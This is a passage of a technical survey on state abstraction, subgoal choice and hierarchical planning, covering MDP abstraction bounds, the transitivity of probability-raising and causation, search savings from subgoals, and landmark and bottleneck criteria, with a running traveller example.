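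Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give a strict rule for grouping states into blocks. They call a division homogeneous if, for each action, all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to any given block. Their algorithm takes any division and finds its coarsest homogeneous refinement. In the traveller's case, she can board the plane from the "airport" block only if she has her passport, so the algorithm splits that block by whether she has it. Leaving the office then leads to one airport block or the other, depending on whether the passport is in her bag, so the algorithm splits the "office" block too. The splitting continues back along the chain to the point where she packs.

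This is often more than an agent needs. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared five criteria for merging states in Markov decision processes, the standard models of choice in which the Markov property holds. The same researchers restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, covering both planning with a known model and Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each state.

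| What merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities for every action | optimal | converges, optimal |
| Value of every action under every policy | optimal | converges, optimal |
| Value of every action under the best policy | optimal | converges, optimal |
| The best action and its value | optimal | may not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
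| The best action only | can be suboptimal | can be suboptimal |

The last row is a case where merging states does harm even though the agent should do the same thing in each. At the airport, a traveller who has her passport should join the queue for the gate. Without it nothing will work, so joining the queue is as good as anything else. The same action is therefore best in both states, but her chance of making the meeting is 0.9 with the passport and zero without it. The harm is done earlier, when she uses a single value for both states to decide where to leave from. Before merging two states, she has to check that they are worth the same to her, as well as that she would act the same way in both.

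Walsh and colleagues compare rules for merging states in a small grid world, where each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The counter affects nothing, and the colour affects only the cost of an action that changes the colour. If merged states must agree on the value of every action, the agent can ignore the counter but must track the colour. If they need only share the best action and its value, the agent can ignore both and still plan optimally. If they need only share the best action, the agent can also ignore the vertical position, but planning with the horizontal position alone gives a suboptimal policy.

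All five criteria require exact agreement, and in many environments no two situations are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore let an agent merge states that nearly agree. In one version, two states may be merged if the value of each action under the best policy differs between them by at most ε. The agent solves the smaller problem and applies the solution to the original one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, its loss compared with optimal behaviour, from any state, is at most

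2ε / (1 − γ)²

They first show that merging changes the apparent value of any action by at most ε / (1 − γ). At worst, the best action looks that much worse than it is and another action looks that much better, so the agent can lose 2ε / (1 − γ) in value from one choice. It may make a similar mistake at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies the maximum loss by 1 / (1 − γ).

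The guarantee is often weak. An agent can obtain at most 1 / (1 − γ), so the bound no longer rules out any possible loss once ε reaches (1 − γ) / 2. With γ at 0.9, the maximum is 10. An ε of 0.01 limits the loss to 2, but an ε of 0.05 allows the agent to lose all 10. With γ at 0.99, an ε of only 0.005 allows a total loss.

An agent that doesn't yet know the best policy can't easily tell which states have similar values under it. It can instead merge states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, but the bound on lost value is then 2ε[1 + γ(|S| − 1)] / (1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of detailed states. For 100 states and a γ of 0.9, this bound is too large to rule out any loss once ε passes about 0.00006. The bound describes the worst case, however, and Abel and colleagues found that approximate merging made problems smaller with a limited loss of performance in their simulated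 environments.

For a single trip, the traveller can do better by calculating directly. Suppose the terminal has two entrances, and her chance of attending the meeting is 0.90 from one and 0.89 from the other. If she treats them as the same place and heads for whichever is easier to reach, she lowers her chance by at most one percentage point. Arriving with a passport and arriving without one differ by 90 percentage points, which is far too large a difference to treat them as the same under either calculation.

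A subgoal usually comes with a way of reaching it, so it makes sense to study state descriptions and courses of action together. In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) combine state abstractions with options (actions that extend over many steps) and identify combinations that guarantee the agent can still represent a nearly optimal policy.

### When raising a probability carries over

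Sometimes an agent only wants to know whether a step helps at all. An event p raises the probability of q if q is more likely with p than without it. Even if p raises the probability of q, and q raises the probability of r, p may lower the probability of r. In the passport case, leaving from the office rather than home raises the probability of reaching the airport from 0.8 to 0.95, and reaching the airport raises the probability of the meeting from zero. Yet leaving from the office lowers the probability of the meeting from 0.72 to 0.0855.

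Eells and Sober (1983), in *Probabilistic Causality and the Question of Transitivity*, proved a condition under which the inference is safe. They were working with a theory on which a cause raises the probability of its effect when other relevant factors stay the same. Their condition is screening off. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, conjecture that Reichenbach had already seen the point, since he supplied the mathematics for it. Write D(x, y) for the difference that x makes to the probability of y, which is P(y | x) − P(y | ¬x). If q screens off p from r, both when q happens and when it doesn't, then

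D(p, r) = D(p, q) × D(q, r)

This follows from writing P(r | p) as P(q | p) P(r | q) + [1 − P(q | p)] P(r | ¬q), writing P(r | ¬p) in the same way, and subtracting. If p raises the probability of q and q raises that of r, both factors on the right are positive, so p raises the probability of r. Neither factor can be more than 1, so the effect usually shrinks at each link. If two steps each raise the probability of the next event by 0.5, the first event raises the probability of the last by only 0.25.

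Atkinson and Peijnenburg also give an identity, adapted from one by Tomoji Shogenji, that holds with or without screening off. It adds two terms to the product above. They measure how much p changes the probability of r by some means other than q, one for the cases in which q happens and one for the cases in which it doesn't. Let D(p, r | q) be the difference that p makes to the probability of r once q is known to have happened. The term for the cases in which q happens is

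D(p, r | q) × P(q | p) × P(q | ¬p) / P(q)

Suppose the traveller leaves from the office half the time. The product is 0.069, the gain from the office making the airport easier to reach. The term above is (0.09 − 0.9) × 0.95 × 0.8 / 0.875, or −0.704, the loss from the missing passport. The other term is zero because she never attends without reaching the airport. The total is −0.635, which is 0.0855 − 0.72.

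The identity shows that screening off is stricter than necessary for this purpose. Patrick Suppes in 1986, and William Roche independently in 2012, found that p may affect r by other means so long as it doesn't make r less likely, whether or not q happens. Atkinson and Peijnenburg require only that the two extra terms don't add up to a negative number. If one of these weaker conditions holds, the agent can be sure that its first step helps, but the product of the links may understate how much.

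Under screening off, r is never more likely given p than given q, but under the weaker conditions it can be. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's example is haemophilia among the descendants of Queen Victoria. Her son Leopold had the disease, his daughter Alice carried the gene, and Alice's son Rupert had the disease too. The son of a carrier has an even chance of inheriting it. If we know only that Leopold was a haemophiliac, Alice might have been either a carrier or a haemophiliac herself, and if she was a haemophiliac, Rupert was certain to have the disease. So Rupert's illness is more likely given Leopold's than given that Alice was a carrier. They note that ordinary screening off returns if we allow Alice three conditions (normal, carrier and haemophiliac) instead of two, which is the same repair as adding the passport to the airport.

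### Boulders and dog bites

Causation might carry along a chain more reliably than probability does. If so, an agent could chain its subgoals safely by relying only on true causal links. The philosopher David Lewis held that causation is transitive, meaning that if a causes b and b causes c, then a causes c. On his original account, an event depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one, and one event causes another if a chain of such dependences connects them, which makes causation transitive by definition.

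Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, argues against this with two cases. In the first, from Ned Hall, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and once it was rolling towards him, he would not have survived without ducking. But nobody would say that the boulder's fall caused his survival. In the second, from Michael McDermott, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand shortly before he is to set off a bomb. He presses the detonator with his left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and pressing the detonator caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion.

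Lewis wanted causation to be transitive so that he could explain cases where an effect doesn't depend directly on its cause. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots his victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The shot plainly caused the death, but the death doesn't depend on it, because the supervisor would have killed the victim anyway. Lewis could use the bullet in flight as an intermediate event: the death depends on the bullet's flight, which depends on the shot, so the shot caused the death. Hitchcock reaches the same conclusion without a chain by holding fixed the fact that the supervisor didn't shoot. Under that assumption, the victim would have lived if the trainee hadn't fired.

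Hitchcock turns this into a general test. A route from one event to another is a path of direct influences. The route is active if changing the first event would still change the last when every intermediate variable off the route is held at its actual value. He proposes that one event causes another if and only if an active route connects them in a suitable model. The route from the trainee's shot to the death is active, and he finds no active route in the other two cases.

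We can check this for the hiker with a simple model. He ducks if and only if the boulder falls, and he survives if the boulder doesn't fall or he ducks. Two routes lead from the fall to his survival, one direct and one through the ducking. If we remove the fall and let his ducking change with it, he doesn't duck, and he survives. If we remove the fall but keep him ducking, he also survives. His survival doesn't change on either route, so neither is active.

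The verdict depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose we add one for whether the boulder is about to hit the hiker. If we hold that variable at its actual value but remove the fall, the boulder is at head height without having fallen, and the hiker has no warning and dies. The route through the ducking now counts as active. Hitchcock requires a suitable model to leave out possibilities we consider too remote to take seriously, which would exclude this one, but he admits that the requirement is pragmatic. He claims only to have removed the reason for believing in transitivity, not to have refuted it. Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives natural conditions under which causation, defined by counterfactuals and structural equations, is transitive.

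A planner can avoid mistakes in these cases without settling the dispute. Suppose someone is deciding whether to push a boulder towards a hiker to keep him alive. If the hiker is certain to duck, and ducking is certain to save him, multiplying the probabilities of the links correctly gives him a survival chance of 1. But his chance is also 1 if nobody touches the boulder, so pushing it gains nothing. Ducking saves his life once the boulder is rolling, but it would be a mistake to credit that value to whatever made him duck. Ducking doesn't screen off the fall, because failing to duck is fatal if the boulder has fallen and harmless otherwise.

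In the dog bite case, the two links rest on different comparisons. The bite determines which hand the terrorist presses with, while the explosion depends on whether he presses at all. An agent that stored "the bite leads to pressing" and "pressing leads to the explosion" might conclude that it could prevent the explosion by keeping dogs away from him. If it predicted what he would do without the bite, it would see that he would press with his other hand.

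A step can also cause an outcome and still have no value to a planner, as in the assassins example. If the supervisor is certain to fire whenever the trainee doesn't, the trainee's shot doesn't make the death any more likely.

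## How much search subgoals save

If each subgoal screens off what came before it, the traveller can plan each stretch of her trip separately. Suppose the trip takes twelve steps and she has ten choices at each. That makes 10¹² possible sequences, and an agent that examined a million a second would need more than eleven days to examine them all. If she already knows two states on her route, one after four steps and one after eight, she can search for a way to the first, then from the first to the second, then from the second to the meeting. Each search covers 10⁴ sequences, so all three cover 3 × 10⁴, which would take the same agent 0.03 seconds.

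With b choices at each of n steps, there are bⁿ possible sequences for a blind search to cover. Subgoals that split the path into m equal stretches reduce this to m × b^(n/m), because each stretch is searched separately and the numbers of sequences are added rather than multiplied.

The longest stretch between subgoals requires most of the search. If the traveller's two subgoals came after two steps and four steps, she would have to search 10⁸ sequences for the remaining eight steps and only 200 for the first two stretches combined. Richard Korf's *Planning as Search* (1987) therefore treats the distance from one subgoal to the next as a basic measure of how hard a problem is. A small detour adds much less search than a long stretch does. If her subgoals lay a little off the shortest route, so that each stretch took five steps, she would search 3 × 10⁵ sequences and her trip would be three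 steps longer.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky made this argument in 1961, calling the intermediate states "islands". In his example, a search of twenty steps with ten branches at each step takes 10²⁰ trials, and four islands reduce that to 5 × 10⁴. Even a planner that tried a million bad sets of islands before finding a good one would do about two billion times less work than blind search. Minsky concluded that practically any ability to plan would help on a difficult problem.

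These figures compare subgoals with blind search, which is a very poor method. Many sequences may lead to the same state, and an agent that remembers the states it has visited need not explore from any of them twice. In a world of 10,000 states with ten actions each, it never has to try more than 10⁵ actions, however long the route. An agent that can also reason backwards from the goal can search from both ends until the two searches meet. A twelve-step route then takes about 2 × 10⁶ sequences without subgoals, and searching each of the three stretches from both ends takes about 600. Subgoals therefore reduce this search by a factor of about 3,300, compared with 33 million for blind search.

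Knoblock (1990), in *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, found that in practice, too, the saving depends on the kind of search. Planning through a simplified version of the puzzle reduced the work exponentially compared with breadth-first search, which explores the whole space. The reduction was smaller compared with depth-first search, which follows one sequence of moves until it fails, and it depended on how often the program had to back up.

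### The cost of finding the subgoals

Suppose now that the traveller doesn't know her subgoals in advance, but has 100 candidates for the first and 100 for the second. She searches the middle stretch separately for each of the 10⁴ pairs, examining 10⁴ sequences each time, or 10⁸ in all. The first and last stretches add only 2 × 10⁶, because each involves one candidate at a time. The total is still about 10,000 times smaller than in blind search. With 10,000 candidates for each subgoal, however, there are 10⁸ pairs, and she has to examine about 10¹² sequences, as many as in blind search.

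She can try fewer sequences by sharing searches. One search from home covers every four-step sequence and finds all the first candidates she can reach. She then needs only one search from each of those, and one from each of the second candidates. This takes about 2 × 10⁶ sequences for 100 candidates at each point, and about 2 × 10⁸ for 10,000. The longer list no longer eliminates the saving, provided she can quickly check whether a state she has reached is on it.

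She can also guess the subgoals. If a proposed pair works with probability p, and each attempt takes 3 × 10⁴ search steps, she needs 3 × 10⁴ / p steps on average to succeed. If one guess in a thousand works, that is 3 × 10⁷ steps. Guessing takes as many steps as blind search when about three guesses in a hundred million work, so even a poor source of subgoals can be useful on long problems.

### Subgoals from a simpler problem

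An agent can find subgoals by solving a simplified version of the problem. The traveller can ignore tickets, timetables and her passport, and plan to get to an airport, fly, and get from the other airport to the meeting. This plan won't work as it stands, but its intermediate states give her subgoals, and she can plan the details between them. Since the 1970s, programs have simplified problems by ignoring some of the preconditions of their actions. The hope is that the simplified problem takes little search to solve because its solution is short.

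Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that this can reduce the search space from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, credit the result to Korf as well and give a derivation that includes the cost of finding the subgoals. Suppose the full solution has n steps and the abstract one has k. Finding the abstract solution costs bᵏ. It divides the rest of the work into k subproblems of n/k steps each, so the total is

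bᵏ + k × b^(n/k)

If k is the square root of n, this comes to (√n + 1) × b^√n. For sixteen steps with ten choices at each step, 10¹⁶ falls to 5 × 10⁴.

The planner can then simplify the simplified problem, and so on, until the top problem has only k steps. Each level multiplies the number of subproblems by k, but every subproblem is only k steps long. The total cost is now

(n − 1) / (k − 1) × bᵏ

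Since k stays fixed as n grows, the amount of search is proportional to the length of the solution. The table assumes that every level has ten choices and doubles the length of the plan in the last column.

| Steps in the solution | Blind search | One abstract level | As many levels as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁴ | 300 | 300 |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁴ | 1,500 |
| 64 | 10⁶⁴ | 9 × 10⁸ | 6,300 |
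| 256 | 10²⁵⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 25,500 |

Knoblock's proof needs five assumptions, which Montgomery and Durfee quote. The number of levels must grow with the logarithm of the solution's length, and the plan must lengthen by the same ratio from each level to the next. With a fixed number of levels, the search still grows exponentially, as the column for one abstract level shows. The subproblems must be equal in size, since otherwise the largest one dominates the search. The planner must find the shortest solution or one no more than a constant factor longer. It must also never have to give up a subproblem's solution or the abstract plan because of trouble elsewhere.

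The Tower of Hanoi meets all five. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With d discs the shortest solution takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves. Ignoring the smallest disc roughly halves that number, so a planner can drop one disc at each level and have as many levels as discs. When Montgomery and Durfee timed a program on the puzzle, its running time grew linearly with the length of the solution if it used abstraction and exponentially if it didn't.

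Subgoals also let several agents work at once. Once the abstract plan sets the airport as a subgoal, a colleague can plan the onward journey while the traveller plans how to get there. Montgomery and Durfee show that the time needed to find a solution can then grow only logarithmically with the solution's length, if there are enough agents and communication takes little time. In the sixteen-step example with a ratio of two, this time falls from 1,500 units to 400, although the total work is the same. They found that abstraction could still help on a robot delivery task that broke many of their assumptions, but it only added overhead when they relaxed the assumptions further.

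The assumption that the planner never has to give up an abstract plan often fails. A plan that ignores passports may turn out to need one the traveller can't get, and then she has to find another plan. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang say that a hierarchy has the downward refinement property if the planner can always fill in the details of an abstract plan, so long as the original problem has a solution. They began their study after noticing, in experiments with two planning programs, that hierarchies without this property sometimes slowed planning.

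They modelled the problem using the probability p that the planner can refine a given abstract plan to the next level. As later researchers summarise the result, the expected search is linear when p is close to 0 or 1, but considerably larger in between. When p is low, nearly every bad plan fails at once, so the planner spends little time on it. In the middle range, a bad plan can survive several levels before it fails, and each level takes more work to fill in than the one above.

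This model still treats the subproblems as independent. Bacchus and Yang point out that if r subproblems of k steps interact, the planner may have to solve them together, which means searching about b^(rk) possibilities. If the traveller's three four-step stretches all interact, she is back to searching 10¹² possibilities.

### When abstraction makes planning slower

Bacchus and Yang's hierarchies caused trouble when plans failed. In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) constructed a problem in which a hierarchical planner can take exponentially longer than necessary and produce an exponentially longer plan, even though every abstract plan can be refined.

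The problem amounts to a set of switches arranged in pairs, all off at the start. The planner can flip the switches in the bottom pair at any time. In every higher pair, it can flip the first switch only when both switches in the pair below are on, and the second only when both are off. The goal is to turn on both switches in the top pair.

With four switches, the efficient plan takes four flips. The planner first flips the second switch of the top pair, which it can do at once because the bottom pair is off. It then turns on the two bottom switches and finally flips the first switch of the top pair. If the planner starts with the first switch of the top pair instead, it needs six flips, because it must turn the bottom pair on, flip that switch, turn the bottom pair off again and then flip the other top switch.

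The difference grows as more pairs are added. Each new pair adds two flips under the good order. Under the bad order, the planner has to turn the pair below on and then off again, and each of those changes requires turning the next pair down on and off as well. Each new pair therefore doubles the length of the plan and adds two more flips. For n switches, the good order takes n flips and the bad order takes 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2.

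| Switches | Flips in the good order | Flips in the bad order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 62 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 40 | 40 | 2,097,150 |

The hierarchy determines the order of the flips. At the most abstract level, the planner considers only one switch of the top pair and plans to flip it. At the next level, it adds flipping the other switch to the end of the plan, and every later level keeps that order. Both hierarchies have the downward refinement property, so the planner never has to backtrack, but the assumption about the length of the solution fails.

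An automatic method for building hierarchies can't be relied on to choose the good order. Knoblock's program ALPINE works out which variables must come above others and then picks any order that fits, so it may produce either hierarchy. Bacchus and Yang's improved version, HIGHPOINT, favors orders in which an abstract plan is likely to be refinable, but here the probability is 1 for both orders, so it can't distinguish between them. Yet Bäckström and Jonsson show that an ordinary planner without a hierarchy can solve the problem in polynomial time if it follows the simple rule of choosing actions already in the plan over new ones.

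They also prove that it is NP-hard to choose, from the orders ALPINE allows, one that lets the planner produce a shortest plan, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in every case. Under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can even always find an order that gets within a constant factor of the shortest plan. Finding good subgoals can therefore be a hard problem itself.

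The switches are an artificial example, and the proof doesn't establish how often real problems behave like them. But Bäckström and Jonsson reply that the Tower of Hanoi, the standard example used to show the benefits of abstraction, is no more realistic. Search time that is linear in the length of its solution is still exponential in the number of discs, because the solution itself grows exponentially, reaching over a million moves for twenty discs. They recommend using abstraction with care rather than giving it up. *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, which later surveyed the question, observes that few methods, if any, guarantee that abstraction will reduce the total time.

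### Many copies of a few subproblems

An agent has reason to put more effort into solving a subproblem if it will meet the same one again. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much an agent gains from this repetition. They divide a Markov decision process into regions, each of which is a subproblem. The exit states of a region are the states outside it that the agent can enter in one step from inside. Two regions are equivalent if their states can be matched so that every action has the same rewards and transition probabilities in both.

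One example is a robot that collects rubbish in a building. Many of the rooms may have the same layout, so what the robot learns about one applies to the others. The saving depends on three quantities: M, the number of states in the largest region, including its exit states; K, the number of different kinds of region; and |E|, the total number of exit states. Hierarchy helps when M × K is much smaller than the total number of states, |S|, and there are few exit states.

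For learning, they bound the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses over T attempts compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. An earlier bound, for an agent that doesn't know about the regions, is proportional to

H^(3/2) × |S| × √(|A| T)

where H is the length of an attempt and |A| the number of actions, leaving out logarithmic factors. For an agent that does know about them, and that still plans optimally, Wen and colleagues replace |S| with M√K.

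Suppose the building has 100 rooms of 20 states each, with two exits per room and only four kinds of room. Then |S| is 2,000 and M√K is 22 × 2, or 44, so the bound on regret is about 45 times lower. Because the bound grows with the square root of T, the number of attempts needed to guarantee a given average performance falls by a factor of about 2,000. Part of the gain comes from having fewer distinct states to learn about. The rest comes from knowing that an action in a room can lead only to that room or its exits, which would make the bound about 9 times lower even if all 100 rooms were different. These figures compare upper limits, so the actual gain could be larger or smaller.

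For planning, the exits matter most. What the robot should do in a room depends on the rest of the building only through the value of each exit. Wen and colleagues call a list of such values an exit profile. Their algorithm takes a small set of profiles, works out the best behaviour for each kind of room under each profile, and then plans the whole route as a series of moves between exits. With X profiles per kind of room, the cost of planning falls from the order of |S|² |A| M to the order of

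X (K M² |A| + |E|²) M

With four actions, 200 exit states and two profiles per kind of room, planning through the exits in the example building takes about 1/170 as much computation as planning without subgoals. If every room had twenty exits instead, nearly every state in the building could be an exit state, and each kind of room would need about twenty profiles. Planning through the exits would then take about five times as much computation as planning without subgoals.

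Two profiles are enough for a room with two exits if the robot can always be sure which exit it will leave by, because it then needs only one way of behaving for each exit. The resulting plan is optimal. If chance affects which exit it leaves by, the best behaviour may depend on the exact values of both exits. With each value rounded to a whole number from 0 to 100, covering every combination takes about 10⁴ profiles for two exits and 10⁶ for three. This number grows in the same way as the traveller's pairs of candidate subgoals did.

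The theorem assumes that the agent already knows how to divide the problem and which regions are alike, so it leaves out the work of learning this. *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* also assumes that the decomposition is known. It studies a high-level agent that sets subgoals for a low-level one, and improves on earlier regret bounds.

In *Learning Problem Decomposition for Efficient Sequential Multi-object Manipulation Planning*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) instead find the subgoals in advance, so that a robot arm can replan quickly when someone disturbs the objects it is handling. For each task, they collected 40 successful demonstrations and used as subgoals the partial descriptions of the scene that appeared in the same order in at least 90 per cent of them. After a disturbance, the robot plans only as far as the subgoal it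 estimates to be nearest and ignores objects it doesn't expect to need. Zhang and colleagues report faster replanning on three benchmarks.

The demonstrations came from 40 runs of a conventional planner on the full task. If each run takes as much search as planning from scratch after a disturbance, the subgoals can't save search overall until the robot has used them more than 40 times. That number is lower if the demonstrations come from people or from work the robot had to do anyway.

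### Learning over long distances

Subgoals can also speed up learning, because they let an agent pass value back many steps at a time. The traveller's learned values moved back one state per trip, so on a 1,000-step route her home would gain no value until the thousandth trip. If she updated each state from the one 25 steps later, 40 trips would be enough. She would also rely on fewer estimates, each of which might be wrong.

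*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested several standard methods for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It used up to 1,000 times more data than usual, on difficult simulated tasks such as steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Many of the methods stopped improving well short of full success. Shortening the horizon helped substantially, whether by updating values over many steps at once or by having one policy set subgoals for another. This suggests that, at least in simulation, more data does not make up for a long horizon.

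A related method, in *Transitive RL* (2025), learns the value of a long path by joining two shorter ones. Let V(s, g) be the value of getting from state s to goal g, with a constant discount for each step. Going through a third state w is one way of getting there, so

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

If each action has only one possible result and w lies on a shortest route from s to g, then V(s, g) equals V(s, w) × V(w, g). The agent can therefore raise its estimate of V(s, g) to the largest such product it can find. Each round of joining paths can double the length of the paths it has values for, so ten rounds can extend one-step paths to 1,024 steps, while one-step updates would need 1,024 rounds.

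The agent still has to find the midpoint w. With 2,000 states, trying every state as a midpoint for every pair of endpoints would take eight billion multiplications. *Transitive RL* avoids this by considering only midpoints that lie between the two states on a recorded path, and by using a softened maximum instead of the single best product. In experiments on thirteen simulated tasks, including mazes, moving blocks and puzzles, the method did better than earlier offline methods for reaching goals on the hardest long tasks.

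The choice of midpoint matters more when outcomes are uncertain. The traveller's best plan, with the taxi as a fallback, was worth 70.9. If the midpoint is reaching the station in time for the train, the product is only 69.3, because it leaves out the fallback. If the midpoint is reaching the airport by ten, which she has to do whichever way she travels, the product is the full 70.9.

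## Which intermediate states make good subgoals

One test of a good subgoal is whether every route to the goal passes through it. The airport was a better midpoint for the traveller than the station because she has to go through the airport on every route but through the station on only one. Researchers have proposed several other tests, which need different information from the agent and sometimes pick different states.

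| Criterion | What the agent puts in | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | one problem: a start, a goal and the available actions | facts that every valid plan makes true at some point |
| Bottlenecks | a map of the states and the moves between them | a score for each state, such as the share of shortest routes that use it |
| Shortest description | a map and the best solutions to many problems on it | a division of the map into regions, with subgoals at the borders |
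| Small width | a family of similar problems and the facts that describe their states | rules for setting subgoals that a very limited search can reach |
| Lowest planning cost | a map, the mix of problems the agent expects, and its search method | the subgoals that best combine short routes with little search |

### Landmarks

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Jörg Hoffmann, Julie Porteous and Laura Sebastia, 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan that solves the problem. Being at the airport is a landmark of the traveller's trip, but it wouldn't be if she could also reach the meeting by overnight coach. Aiming for a landmark never rules out a plan that solves the problem, since every such plan includes it, but the agent can still arrive there in a bad condition, such as without a passport.

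A planner can test whether a fact is a landmark by removing every action that produces the fact and checking whether the problem still has a solution. In general, this is as hard as planning. Hoffmann and his colleagues therefore run the test on a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false. Any plan that solves the real problem also solves the simplified one, so if the simplified problem can't be solved without the fact, the real one can't be either. Every landmark the test finds is therefore real, but it misses some.

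Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, look for the same kind of state to explain why a problem has no solution. In their example, a planetary rover on a grid of 25 cells must collect soil from cell 1 and rock from cell 14, then drive to its base. Mountains and craters block some of the cells. The task specifies two stops, and the method finds five more that the rover can't avoid. Every valid plan visits cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14 in that order. To find these stops, the method treats each possible route as a list of cells and looks for the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in all of them. It then checks the stops one by one. With ten units of battery charge, the rover can't reach cell 13, so the operator learns where the plan fails.

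A landmark isn't always a helpful subgoal. The traveller's front door is a landmark of nearly every trip she makes, but she can get to it without searching, so aiming for it doesn't reduce her search. Many problems also have no landmarks between the start and the goal. In a city with a grid of streets, no single crossing lies on every route from one side to the other, but a crossing halfway may still be worth aiming for.

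### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a state through which many routes between other states pass. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared eight ways of choosing subgoals, including three simple measures taken from the map. Betweenness centrality is the share of shortest routes between all pairs of states that pass through a given state. Özgür Şimşek and Andrew Barto had already used it to find subgoals for learning agents. Degree centrality is the number of neighbours a state has. QCut divides the map into two groups with few links between them and favours the states nearest the division.

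Suppose three villages in the north all have roads to one another, and so do three villages in the south. One village in each group also has a road to a junction between them. These seven places form 21 pairs. If we include the pairs that begin or end at the place we are scoring, the junction is on the shortest route for 15 of them, each of the two villages next to it is on 14, and each of the other four is on 6. Betweenness is therefore highest for the junction. Degree centrality is highest for the two villages next to it, because they have three roads each and the junction has two.

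Because bottlenecks depend on the map, agents with very different bodies can share them. *Topological Necessities* (2026) tests this with "gates", bottleneck-like places that a program finds in recordings of movement through a maze. A simulated humanoid used gates found in recordings of a simple moving point as its subgoals, without retraining them. It scored 96.1, compared with 58.8 for a method that had the map but aimed directly for the goal. With gates from recordings of a four-legged robot, the humanoid scored 91.0. The humanoid had its own controller for walking, so only the choice of places carried over. In another test, the experimenters changed the layout but kept the old recordings, and the program returned the same 18 gates. If a doorway were blocked, the program would presumably keep sending the humanoid there until it had new recordings.

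Ordinary betweenness gives every pair of places the same weight, but real agents make some trips much more often than others. For example, if the traveller visits only the three northern villages, the junction is useless to her.

### Short descriptions and narrow searches

Alec Solway and colleagues, in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), defined the best division of a map as the one that gives the shortest total description of the solutions to all the problems the agent usually faces. A division shortens the description if many solutions share a partial route, because the agent can describe that route once and refer to it by name. Nine routes run from the three northern villages to the three southern ones. With the junction as a subgoal, the agent can build all nine from three routes to the junction and three routes from it. With ten villages on each side, it could build 100 routes from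 20 parts.

The result is a set of regions, which the agent still has to turn into subgoals. When a route crosses from one region into the next, either the last state of the old region or the first state of the new one could be the subgoal. The criterion also measures only how briefly an agent can write down routes it already has, and leaves out the work of finding them.

Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner start from that work in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*. They consider a breadth-first search that keeps a state only if something is true in it for the first time. At width 1, that must be a single fact that was true in no earlier state. At width 2, a new pair of facts is also enough. A problem with 100 true-or-false facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, but the search keeps at most 100 of them at width 1 and about 5,000 at width 2. A problem has small width if such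 a narrow search is sure to find a shortest solution.

A well-chosen subgoal can lower the width a search needs. Suppose a courier has to find a parcel and carry it to an address. A search at width 1 finds the parcel easily, because each new place the courier could go to is a new fact. After the pick-up, however, she may have to go back through places the search has already visited. Neither "at the bridge" nor "holding the parcel" is new by then, so the search discards the state. It needs width 2, where the combination "at the bridge, holding the parcel" counts as new. If picking up the parcel is a subgoal, a new search starts there with no record of the places visited earlier, and width 1 is enough for both halves.

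Bonet and Geffner observe that in many standard test problems, a goal consisting of a single fact has width 2 or less, however many objects there are. The goal of delivering fifty parcels can have a very large width, but an agent can split it into subgoals of delivering one more parcel, each with a small width. Such subgoals let the agent solve these problems in polynomial time, although its solutions may be longer than necessary.

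### Planning cost

If an agent wants subgoals in order to save search, it can choose them by how much search they save. Correa and colleagues put this idea into three equations, one for each level of planning. The lowest level finds a route from a state s to a subgoal z. The search method returns a route π after running for a time t, and both may depend on chance, so the value of aiming for z is an average:

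R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) [−|π| − t]

Here |π| is the length of the route, and the sum runs over all the routes and running times that the search might produce. Route length and running time both have a minus sign because shorter routes and faster searches are better.

At the middle level, the agent decides what to aim for next. Z is its set of subgoals and g its final goal:

V_g(s) = max over z in Z or z = g of [R(s, z) + V_g(z)], with V_g(g) = 0

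This is the Bellman equation with a whole search in place of each action. The agent can always skip subgoals by choosing g itself.

At the top level, the agent chooses the set Z. Let p(s, g) be the probability that it will have to get from s to g. The value of a set of subgoals is

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) V_g(s)

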